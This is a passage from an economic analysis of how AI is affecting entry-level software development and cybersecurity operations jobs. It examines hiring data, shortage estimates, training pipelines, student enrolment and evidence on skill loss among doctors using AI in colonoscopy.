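Employers also asked for more experience. The average developer advertisement asked for 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 a year later. Westby and colleagues calculated that the average would have risen by about 0.35 years, slightly more than it did, if employers had advertised the same mix of job titles throughout. Firms were therefore asking for more experience under the same titles, so a graduate could see just as many advertisements for a "software engineer" but qualify for fewer of them.

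Learning AI skills did not protect beginners either. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies that asked for such skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%, while senior ones fell by only 9%. (The paper gives the junior fall as 86%, because it divides the decline by the later number.)

The timing weakens the case that AI caused the shift away from junior staff. The shift began almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before most firms could have reorganised their work around it.

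### Young developers on the payroll

Job advertisements do not always lead to hires, so payroll records provide a useful check. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, still showed a large decline for that age group, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest.

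The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) contains a similar figure, 19%, but it covers young workers in all the occupations most exposed to AI, not only developers. Their employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

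Firms did this by hiring fewer young people. Young people already in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs more often than those in other occupations. Young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later narrowed. The faster growth fits Autor and Thompson's theory if AI takes over the simple tasks. But as with the accounting clerks, average pay may have risen only because firms employed fewer low-paid people.

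The payroll sample contains few very small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by about 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only two in the Census Bureau's national survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points.

However, the evidence from comparing workers within the same firm has weakened. In 2025, this comparison showed a relative decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes software developers. With the same method and better data, the decline is about 5%, which could be due to chance.

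### Firms that started using Copilot earlier

The best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from research on Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,425 large firms that already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. Firms had 1.8% more software engineers after adopting Copilot, but this simple comparison is misleading because they had already been growing before they bought it.

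Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates when the firms' existing contracts came up for review. GitHub had set these dates before it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023, and its sales staff could offer the new product at each review. Firms with early reviews so heard about Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to how many engineers they wanted.

Twelve months after a review, the share of firms using Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and technical hiring was about 8% lower. Only about a fifth of the firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the whole fall in hiring must have come from them. In logarithms, the effect on those firms is:

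−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45

Technical hiring fell by 36%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, but hiring of juniors who run computer systems and infrastructure did not change. Departures showed no detectable change.

A fall in hiring of that size has a smaller effect on total employment. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, 15 leave each year, and it normally hires 20, so it grows to 105. If it hires 36% fewer, it takes on about 13 and ends the year with 98, without laying anyone off.

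The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 65%. It applies to large firms whose decision to buy GitHub Copilot depended on the date of a contract review, and keener buyers may have responded differently. Microsoft employs Dillon and owns GitHub, although it is hard to say which result would have suited the company. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly helped developers who stayed in charge of the work. Tools that complete whole tasks alone could have a larger effect.

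### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

Software firms faced other changes in 2022 besides AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive to finance new products, and technology firms had just hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that year also stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, points out that software job advertisements peaked before ChatGPT was released. These causes probably explain much of the drop in total hiring, but they explain less well why beginners fared so much worse than experienced developers.

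The gap kept widening even after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which it should not have done if rates were the main cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, also argue that rates are a poor explanation for the drop in entry-level hiring. In their payroll data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 17.9 to 17.8 points. That test is less convincing than it looks, because its measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries.

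Over-hiring explains part of the gap. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and it has since fallen about 30. A return to the 2018–19 level accounts for 13 of those points, leaving about 17 that over-hiring does not explain. These figures cover all exposed occupations, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, so young people outside software have fallen behind too. But that test cannot show whether over-hiring caused the decline among young developers, because it leaves them out.

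Offshoring, which remote work has made easier, could also reduce junior vacancies in the United States. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it makes little difference in payroll data, narrowing the gap from 18 points to between 15 and 17. Raymond and Dillon's figures appear to include the firms' staff worldwide, in which case moving a job abroad would not by itself reduce the hiring they measured.

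The gap shrinks most, from 18 to 9 points, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something besides AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect.

A general slowdown might explain the whole pattern. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. But these figures can miss harm to beginners, because a graduate who works in a café while looking for a first developer job counts as employed.

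The evidence suggests that interest rates and over-hiring caused most of the early fall in junior hiring and that AI has since made it worse. With the fullest set of adjustments, the Stanford dashboard shows a statistically significant decline in exposed occupations only from 2024, and it attributes the earlier decline mainly to other causes. Westby and colleagues' main comparison ends in 2023, so their 14% figure probably overstates AI's share.

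### Why growing demand helps experienced staff more

More demand for software creates more work for junior developers only if demand grows faster than AI removes their tasks. Suppose a firm builds ten features a year. Each needs 30 hours from a senior developer, who designs and reviews it, and 60 hours from a junior, who writes and tests the code. AI then cuts the junior's part to 20 hours per feature.

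| | Features built | Senior hours | Junior hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 300 | 600 |
| With AI, same demand | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| With AI, demand doubles | 20 | 600 | 400 |
| With AI, demand triples | 30 | 900 | 600 |

If demand doubles, the firm needs twice as many senior hours but a third fewer junior hours than before. Junior hours return to their old level only if demand triples, which also triples the senior hours needed. If the firm can find only 50% more senior hours, it can build 15 features and needs 300 junior hours, half as many as before. In this example, a shortage of experienced developers makes beginners worse off because it limits how much software the firm can build.

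The opposite could happen if AI let juniors do senior work, as Autor hopes. Westby and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced developers gained the most from AI. A firm that could not find senior developers would then have good reason to hire juniors and give them harder work. So far, though, firms seem to prefer having senior developers use AI for work they would have given to juniors. In the Copilot study, new hires for coding jobs became more senior on average, and the advertisements asked for more experience. Hiring this way also means fewer people are on the way to becoming senior.

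This outcome fits the third view best. Beginners were not scarce, so there was no shortage to protect them or to give firms a particular reason to automate their work. Demand was strong enough to raise total employment, but the tasks left to people were mostly ones that experienced developers do.

### Signs that the protection is ending

By late 2026 demand for engineers had almost stopped growing. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. The number has fallen every year since 2022.

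These hiring counts must be incomplete. Bessen's figures imply that the number of developers has grown by about 120,000 a year, and 113,000 hires would not account for that even if no one had left. The counts come from career data on 124 million professionals and may miss developers with other job titles, while some of the growth in Bessen's figures may come from people whose titles changed. The downward trend in hiring is more reliable than the number of hires.

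Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen 44% while hiring has fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are becoming harder to find, which would suggest a real shortage of experienced people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) also reports that senior and AI-related roles are leading a recovery in software listings. But employers may be advertising more freely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling. Openings for recruiters have almost quadrupled since mid-2023, however, so engineering hiring may soon pick up.

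Unemployment would probably be a late sign of automation's effect on jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting the American labour market through slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

The clearest sign that growth in demand no longer protects these jobs would be a fall in the combined number of programmers and developers while software output was still growing. Output per developer would then be rising faster than demand. The number of developers has grown by about 5.5% a year since 2022. If demand kept growing at the same rate, output per developer would have to rise by about 12% a year instead of 6% to stop that growth. AI that completes whole programming tasks could plausibly cause such a rise, and Bessen's productivity figures end in 2025, too early to include much of its effect.

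An earlier sign would be the decline spreading to older developers. In the July 2026 payroll figures, developers' employment had fallen sharply at ages 22 to 25 and modestly among the next-youngest groups. If employment also began to fall among developers in their late thirties and forties, experience would no longer be protecting them. Firms have so far cut junior posts by not hiring. If dismissals of experienced developers rose at firms that still had openings for engineers, that would suggest that even a shortage no longer protected existing employees.

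## Security operations: whether unfilled posts show how much work is waiting

Cybersecurity has the largest claimed shortage of the four occupations. In 2024 ISC2, a membership body that certifies security workers, estimated that the world had 5.5 million of them and needed 4.8 million more. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* (2024) and other press reports described this as a need for 87% more staff. By the calculation used for radiologists, output per worker could rise 87% before anyone was surplus, and few workplace studies of AI have found gains that large. But output could rise that far without creating a surplus only if employers would pay for the work that the additional 4.8 million people would do.

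### One alert from detection to response

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often day and night. If an accountant in Leeds logs in at 2 a.m. and the same account logs in from Brazil an hour later, a rule in the monitoring software raises an alert because nobody could make that journey in an hour. A first-line analyst then reviews the alert, a step called triage. If the accountant was using a service that routes the connection through Brazil, the analyst closes the alert as a false alarm. If the analyst finds no harmless explanation, a more experienced colleague investigates which files the account has opened and whether other accounts have behaved similarly. If the attack is real, the team locks the account, disconnects infected machines and tells managers, and sometimes regulators and customers.

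Ordinary software has long handled detection. AI agents, which carry out several steps without waiting for instructions, now take on much of the triage. An agent can look up the accountant's usual logins, compare the pattern with known attacks, write a short explanation, and close the alert or pass it on. It can also collect evidence for the investigation. Beginners have usually done this work, and Ross's list of the tasks that AI may do instead of them starts with telling attacks from false alarms. People still tend to decide on any response that could itself do damage, because disconnecting the wrong server can stop a factory. In a July survey by ISC2 (2026), 80% of respondents thought it very important to know when to override an AI system's decision.

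The effect on staff depends on how many alerts the agent can close. Suppose a centre gets 1,000 alerts a day and a first review takes ten minutes. Its analysts have 100 hours a day between them, so they review 600 alerts and leave 400 unread. They could work 67% faster before running out of alerts. Now suppose an agent reviews all 1,000 and passes on the 100 it cannot explain, which are harder and take a person half an hour each. The analysts then need only 50 hours, so half of their time is free even though 40% of the alerts used to go unread.

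The agent will also close some real attacks by mistake. If two of the 1,000 alerts are real and the agent wrongly closes 5% of the real ones, it misses an attack about once every ten days. Analysts who opened 600 alerts in random order would leave almost one real attack a day unread. In practice, analysts miss fewer because they start with the most urgent alerts. As in the earlier example of a machine that makes more mistakes than a person, a short-staffed centre would gain from the agent even if a fully staffed one would not.

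Security workers give mixed reports of how AI affects their work. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 28% of respondents had built AI tools into their operations, and 63% of the teams using such tools reported a significant boost to productivity. In the July 2026 survey, 35% said they spent less time on hands-on work, 32% said they spent more and 33% noticed no change. These are impressions, and they do not show how many attacks the tools missed or how many people each team employed.

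### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

ISC2 (2024) calculates the gap in two steps. It takes the number of security jobs that organisations would like to have over the next year and subtracts the number of current workers. It then subtracts the net number of people expected to join the field:

gap = (jobs wanted − current workers) − (people joining − people leaving)

If employers have 100 workers and want 150, and 15 people will join the field while five will leave, the gap is 50 − 10 = 40.

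The number of jobs wanted comes largely from a survey of 15,852 security staff and managers, who judged what their organisations needed to be properly secure. According to ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), hiring freezes and layoffs do not affect the gap, because an organisation needs the same staff whether or not it has the money to hire them. The gap can therefore grow while employers are cutting back. In 2024 it grew by 19%, while the number of security workers rose by 0.1%. When ISC2 asked respondents with too few staff for the main cause, 39% chose a lack of budget and 35% a lack of qualified people. Posts without a budget do not count as a shortage here.

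The 87% is also based on two different groups of countries. ISC2 had no reliable data on the number of security workers in China and India, so it left both countries out of the 5.5 million. But it included them in the gap, where they account for 3.1 million of the 4.8 million missing workers, according to the country figures in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024). Without them the gap is about 1.64 million, or 30% of the workforce, so most of the apparent protection comes from this mismatch in the data.

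American figures raise another doubt. CircleID's *Cybersecurity workforce needs to grow 145 percent worldwide* (2019) reports that ISC2 put the American workforce at 804,700 in 2019 and the shortage at 498,480. By 2024 ISC2's estimate of the workforce had risen by 494,000, almost exactly the 2019 shortage, yet it still estimated a shortage of 504,307. Part of the rise in the workforce may come from changes in method, and the threat did grow over those years. Managers may also raise their idea of a full team as the team grows, in which case the shortage would never end however many people employers hired.

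### Why other counts differ

The consulting firm BCG (2024) counted 7.1 million security workers worldwide and 2.8 million unfilled jobs. There is no agreed definition of a security worker, since many people look after security as part of another job. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), commissioned by a US government statistics agency, estimates that the United States has between 164,000 and 3.49 million security workers, depending on whether researchers count one official occupation or nine.

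The same report compares two counts of unfilled jobs in 2023 with the openings listed on commercial job sites. ISC2 put the number at 480,000, and CyberSeek, a website that tracks the American security job market, put it at 570,000. A search of the job sites found only 14,000 to 55,000 open positions, depending on the site and the search terms.

Much of the difference arises because CyberSeek adds up all the advertisements placed over a year. If employers place 570,000 advertisements a year and each stays open for a month, about 47,500 are open at any time. Many advertisements are also for posts left by people who moved to another security job, and these moves do not change the amount of security work. CyberSeek (2025) estimated that in June 2025 the supply of workers was 74% of demand, which would imply a margin of 35%, but counting a year's advertisements probably inflates that figure too.

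| Count | Workers | Missing or unfilled | Rise in output per worker that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, world, 2019 | 2.8 million | 4.07 million | 145% |
| ISC2, world, 2024 | 5.46 million | 4.76 million | 87% |
| ISC2, 2024, without China and India | 5.46 million | 1.64 million | 30% |
| BCG, world, 2024 | 7.1 million | 2.8 million | 39% |
| ISC2, United States, 2024 | 1.30 million | 504,000 | 39% |
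| CyberSeek, United States, 2023 | 1.18 million | 570,000 | 48% |
| Jobs open at one time, United States | 1.18 to 1.34 million | 14,000 to 55,000 | 1% to 5% |

The figure in the last row is probably too low, because employers do not advertise every job on these sites, and some stop advertising posts they have failed to fill. But a margin of a few percent is much closer to American manufacturing's than to British radiology's.

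ISC2 has since stopped publishing the estimate. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents now considered critical skills more important than extra staff. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs had risen from 44% to 59% in a year, and the share saying they had the right number of staff had risen from 30% to 34%.

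### Budgets and advertised jobs

Employers have cut back their security teams despite the shortage, which is a reason to doubt that it protects staff from automation. In the 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported a hiring freeze in their security team over the past year, 36% a budget cut and 24% layoffs. Cuts were most common at organisations with at least 10,000 staff, of which 49% had frozen hiring and 32% had laid off security workers. Yet 72% of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly raises the risk of a breach. Employers evidently accept some of that risk to save money, so they do not always hire the staff they need.

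The number of advertised jobs has also fallen. The staffing firm CyberSN counted 235,786 American security job postings from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in its four years of data (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). But 2025 was unusually strong, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024 (Zorz, *The cyber talent shortage?*, 2026).

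The change in the kinds of jobs advertised is more informative. CyberSN classes the engineers and analysts who run and monitor security controls as "defense", which includes most of the work of an operations centre. Their share of postings fell from 47.1% in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026. The total fell too, so the number of defence postings dropped by about 24%, compared with 5% for all other security jobs. Postings in governance, risk and compliance, the teams that answer to auditors and regulators, rose by about 36%. Many of the new ones were for lawyers. New rules on reporting attacks and managing risk have created work for people, but little of it is what first-line analysts do.

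None of this shows that AI caused the fall in postings. Job postings also exclude people who already have jobs, so they don't show how employment has changed. The number of full-time information security analysts in the United States rose from 156,000 in 2022 to 251,000 in 2025, according to *Employed full time* (2026), a table in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The figures come from a household survey that includes few analysts, so the 34% jump in 2023 may be partly chance. Growth slowed to 11% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The data end before postings fell in 2026, so they cannot show whether employment fell too.

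The Bureau of Labor Statistics has become less optimistic about information security jobs but still expects strong growth. Its *Information Security Analysts*, updated in August 2026, projects 21% more jobs between 2025 and 2035, down from the 29% projected a year earlier for 2024 to 2034. The analysts' median pay rose by 3.4% in the year to May 2025, to $129,180, compared with a 9% rise for American radiologists during their own shortage.

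### What managers report about AI and their teams

The SANS Institute, which sells security training, and its certification arm GIAC published a survey of 947 people in 2026. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 72% were security leaders, 16% worked in recruitment or personnel, and 12% did both. More than half were in North America. Few could have been first-line analysts, so the survey mostly describes how managers see their teams.

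When SANS asked respondents to choose the greater problem, 60% chose skills missing from their current team and 40% chose an inability to hire enough people, compared with 52% and 48% a year earlier. The question did not measure how serious either problem is, and SANS has a commercial interest in skills gaps because it sells training. Still, ISC2 found the same shift, even though it had spent years publicising a shortage of people. If most teams mainly lack skills, the number of empty posts is a poor measure of how much routine work is waiting.

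SANS also reports that 74% of organisations see AI affecting the size or structure of their security teams. The effect was slight for 31%, moderate or significant for 39% and extreme for 4%. The question did not distinguish teams that had grown from teams that had shrunk.

Under the label "role reductions", SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026, full report) gives its highest figure, 32%, to analysts in operations centres. Analysts who study threats come next with 26%, and staff who respond to incidents have 22%. But the title of the chart with these figures describes them as roles where AI is changing the mix of tasks. A manager whose analysts now check an AI agent's conclusions could have selected that role without cutting any jobs. When SANS asked about AI's main effects, 49% chose less time spent on manual analysis, and only 16% chose a smaller headcount (18% in the chart). The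 survey is good evidence that AI is changing analysts' work first, but weak evidence that they are losing their jobs.

The survey is better evidence of where the shortage lies, which is mainly among experienced staff. Only 4% of respondents said entry-level posts were the hardest to fill, while 72% named posts that require at least five years' experience. More than half said hiring a senior person took six months or longer, compared with a tenth for a beginner. CyberSN's data show the same preference for experience, with only 7.3% of defence postings open to beginners. AI is therefore taking over the work of beginners, who are the easiest to hire.

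A margin calculated for the whole team doesn't show this. Suppose a centre employs 12 first-line analysts and four investigators, and has two vacancies, both for investigators. The margin is 12.5% for the whole team (two vacancies to 16 employees), but 50% for the investigators and zero for the first-line analysts. If an agent doubles the number of alerts each first-line analyst can handle, six of the 12 are immediately surplus. The employer could train some of them as investigators, but it has only two such posts to fill.

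### Whether attackers keep creating work

Security workers, unlike translators and radiologists, face opponents. Attackers use AI to write convincing emails and look for weaknesses, so the amount of defensive work may grow even if its price never falls. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents had experienced AI-assisted attempts to trick staff in the past year, and 23% had seen attacks they suspected were powered by AI. Organisations' own AI systems also need protecting, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives as one reason for its growth forecast. On this argument, defenders never run out of work, because attackers respond to each improvement in defenders' tools by improving their own.

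The argument is sound but incomplete, because more attacks do not necessarily mean more work for people. In the earlier example, the agent left analysts with 50 hours of work for the 100 hours they had. If attackers doubled the number of alerts to 2,000, the agent would pass on 200 and the analysts would be fully busy again. Attackers could get the same result with no extra attacks by disguising them well enough that the agent passed on 20% of alerts instead of 10%. But if the agent improved and passed on only 5%, alerts would have to quadruple to 4,000 to keep the analysts fully busy. Attacks therefore protect first-line analysts' jobs only while attackers improve faster than the agents.

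Employers also have to pay for the extra defence, and they may buy software instead of hiring. Attackers presumably did not become less active in 2026, but employers advertised a quarter fewer security jobs. AI has created few new security jobs so far. Zorz reports that postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in a year, but only to about 2,400, or 1% of the total. Defence postings fell by about 31,000 between 2023 and 2026.

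Some of the new demand also goes to people who already have the experience. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) covers an industry analysis that found AI is making technical security jobs more strategic. But in CyberSN's data, 14.6% of American security postings mentioned AI in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier. Even if such ads did double, adding AI to the requirements for an existing post does not create another post.

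The argument that attackers create work is much stronger for investigators and for people who respond to serious attacks. They need time to understand an unfamiliar attack, and a mistaken response can be expensive. They are also the people employers find hard to hire. Their jobs would probably be safe for some years even without a shortage, because they still do the difficult part of the work.

### Counting the alerts that nobody reads

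Security operations centres could measure unmet work better than most workplaces can, because their software records when each alert arrived and when somebody opened it. An employer could count the alerts that nobody opened in the year before it bought an AI agent and multiply that count by the time a review takes. If 400 alerts a day go unread and each takes ten minutes to review, about 67 hours of work are left undone each day. That figure does not depend on how many staff a manager would like to have. It would still need correcting, because a badly written detection rule can produce thousands of alerts that are not worth reviewing.

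A fair test of the agents would mix simulated attacks with ordinary alerts and compare how many the agents and the analysts missed. Speed alone is weak evidence, because an agent that closed every alert would be fast but miss every attack. The test should also record how long people spend checking the agents' conclusions, since false alarms cancelled much of the time that AI saved in breast screening.

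Researchers could then compare short-staffed and fully staffed centres using the method described earlier for employers in general, but with unread alerts instead of vacancies. They would need payroll records that separate first-line analysts from investigators.

As in radiology, the records would have to include outside suppliers. A fifth of respondents to ISC2's 2025 survey said their organisations outsource work to make up for missing skills. Many companies also buy round-the-clock monitoring from specialist firms, and job cuts at those firms would not show on their clients' payrolls.

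## How lost entry-level jobs reduce the later supply of experts

Software firms and security teams mainly lack experienced people, yet they offer few openings to beginners. Since experienced workers have to start as beginners, employers who give the simple work to AI may be prolonging their own shortage.

### A shortage that takes ten years to appear

Suppose a field has 10,000 experts and 4% of them leave each year, roughly the rate at which British radiologists are likely to retire. Employers replace them by hiring 400 beginners a year, who need ten years to become experts. AI then takes over the simplest tasks, and employers cut hiring by 30%, to 280 beginners a year. The number of experts stays the same for ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. After that it falls, at first by 120 a year, because 280 people qualify and 400 leave.

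In the long run, the number of experts equals the number of beginners who start each year multiplied by the average number of years each one works as an expert. A loss of 4% a year means an average of 25 years, so 400 beginners a year sustain 10,000 experts and 280 sustain 7,000. The decline is gradual because fewer people leave as the field shrinks. Once the smaller intakes have been qualifying for *t* years:

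experts = 7,000 + 3,000 × 0.96^*t*

| Years after the cut | Experts if employers keep taking on 280 | Experts if employers return to 400 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 8,990 | 8,990 |
| 30 | 8,330 | 9,330 |
| 50 | 7,590 | 9,700 |
| Long run | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Employers who restore entry-level hiring as soon as the shortage appears still lose experts for another ten years. If the field lacked 1,000 experts before the cut and the work stayed the same, it would lack about 2,000 after twenty years, whether or not employers restored hiring when the shortage appeared.

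Anyone who counted trainees would see the problem much earlier, since their number falls from 4,000 to 2,800 in the first ten years. Rohde expects managers to miss it because AI's output makes it look as though the firm no longer needs the skill behind the work. Rohde's argument is conceptual, with no new data, but the calculation shows how long such a mistake could go unnoticed.

### Why no employer trains for the others

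Suppose a beginner earns $50,000 a year, takes up $20,000 of an expert's time and does simple work worth $60,000. Training then costs the employer $10,000 a year, or $30,000 over three years. If the trained worker stays for another five years and brings the employer a net gain of $20,000 a year, the employer gains $70,000 overall. Now suppose AI can do the same simple work for $15,000 a year. The beginner's work is now worth no more than that, so training costs $55,000 a year, or $165,000 over three years, and the employer loses $65,000 overall.

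Training may still be worth the money for the field as a whole, because the worker will be useful for 25 years. But other employers will get most of that benefit, and they can hire the worker without paying for the training. Each employer does best if the others do the training, even though all of them need experts later.

Beginners could in principle pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, but in the example, even one who worked for nothing would still cost the employer $5,000 a year. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this limit. Experts cannot write down much of what they know, so beginners learn this tacit knowledge by working beside them. A court could not check whether an expert had passed it on, and a lender could not seize it if the beginner failed to repay a loan. Beginners therefore exchange their labour for training,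 and AI makes that labour less valuable.

In Ide's model, training can get worse even if employers hire as many beginners as before. Suppose 120 beginners each acquire the skill of the expert they work for. Ten top experts have a skill of 100 and take four beginners each, and the other 80 beginners work for experts with a skill of 60. The next generation's average skill is about 73. If automation reduces the number of beginners each expert needs to three, the top ten train 30 people, the other 90 learn from weaker experts, and the average falls to 70. But if automation also saves enough supervision time for each top expert to run two projects with three beginners each, the top ten train 60 people and the average rises to 80.

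Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of entry-level jobs better than a gain in time for supervising beginners, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners went. Westby and colleagues found that the fall in junior software vacancies relative to senior ones was concentrated in larger firms and larger labour markets. If beginners learn most in those firms and markets, counting lost vacancies understates the damage to the later supply of experts.

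### How students respond

Students can reduce the supply of future experts by avoiding a field before employers cut entry-level jobs. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that American enrolment in computer science in the autumn of 2026 was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 10.4% lower among graduate students, while total enrolment barely changed. Graduate enrolment in the subject had already fallen by 14.0% the year before, making a combined fall of about 23%, not far from the 30% in the example. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that, among students in the ten most popular bachelor's subjects, those in computer science are also the least likely to return for a second year.

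AI explains only part of the decline. Michigan Public (2026) attributes much of the fall in graduate numbers to federal policies that disrupted student visas and cancelled research funding. Enrolment is also falling from a very high level. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024 and then dropped to 555, which is still almost double the 2015 figure (MarketWatch, 2026).

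Students do not seem to be avoiding every subject that AI might affect. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* reports that engineering enrolment has grown, although researchers also class engineering as highly exposed to AI. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey about generative AI in computing education, 79% of high-school students said generative AI had not influenced whether they would study computing. But if most of the other 21% decided against computing, that would be more than enough to explain a 12% fall.

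Students may be reacting to news about jobs, as Richard Freeman argued in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). When engineers' starting pay is high, many students choose engineering. They graduate together years later and push pay down, so fewer students choose the field, which causes the next shortage. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. The petroleum engineers described earlier went through the first half of one.

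In *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, Freeman reviews estimates and finds that a 1% rise in a profession's pay raises the number of people entering it by about 2% to 3%. At that rate, entry would fall by 30% if students expected pay to be only 11% to 16% lower.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agree that enrolment is very sensitive to career prospects, but argue that students also try to forecast demand rather than looking only at current pay. Their model fits the American data reasonably well. If students do forecast, some would enrol when intake is small because they expect experts to be scarce later, which would dampen the cycle. But forecasting is much harder when training takes ten years and nobody knows what AI will do by then. Immigration can also shorten a shortage, because a country can bring in engineers within about a year, according to an appendix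 published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies. That works less well if employers everywhere have stopped training beginners.

The number of training places still limits the supply of American radiologists. Applications to train fell 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, according to the APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, while applicants for all medical specialties fell by about 2%. Murray Reicher, who runs an imaging software company, suspects in *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) that the threat of AI is slightly reducing the supply of radiologists. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education* gives this some support, reporting that 26% of surveyed students in Switzerland who did not plan to specialise in radiology gave AI as one reason. But American hospitals have kept adding places, and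 there are still plenty of applicants to fill them. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 second-year posts, the main route into the specialty. Programmes filled 1,238 diagnostic radiology posts of all kinds that year, up from 1,216 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie (2026).

### Whether using AI weakens skills

Losing beginners would matter more if AI also made the remaining experts less skilled. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths but did not use it in every examination. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found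 at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

The drop may have had other causes. Zhou notes that the patients differed before and after, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre UK that the heavier workload might explain the result (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the loss was mainly among less dangerous growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* counted this study as the only direct evidence of such skill loss that its search found.

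*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
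|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear lasting gain or loss in either group. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that this effect may fade when the AI is removed. If so, the risk is greatest in places that use AI every day but sometimes have to work without it. The Norwegian result is imprecise, since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

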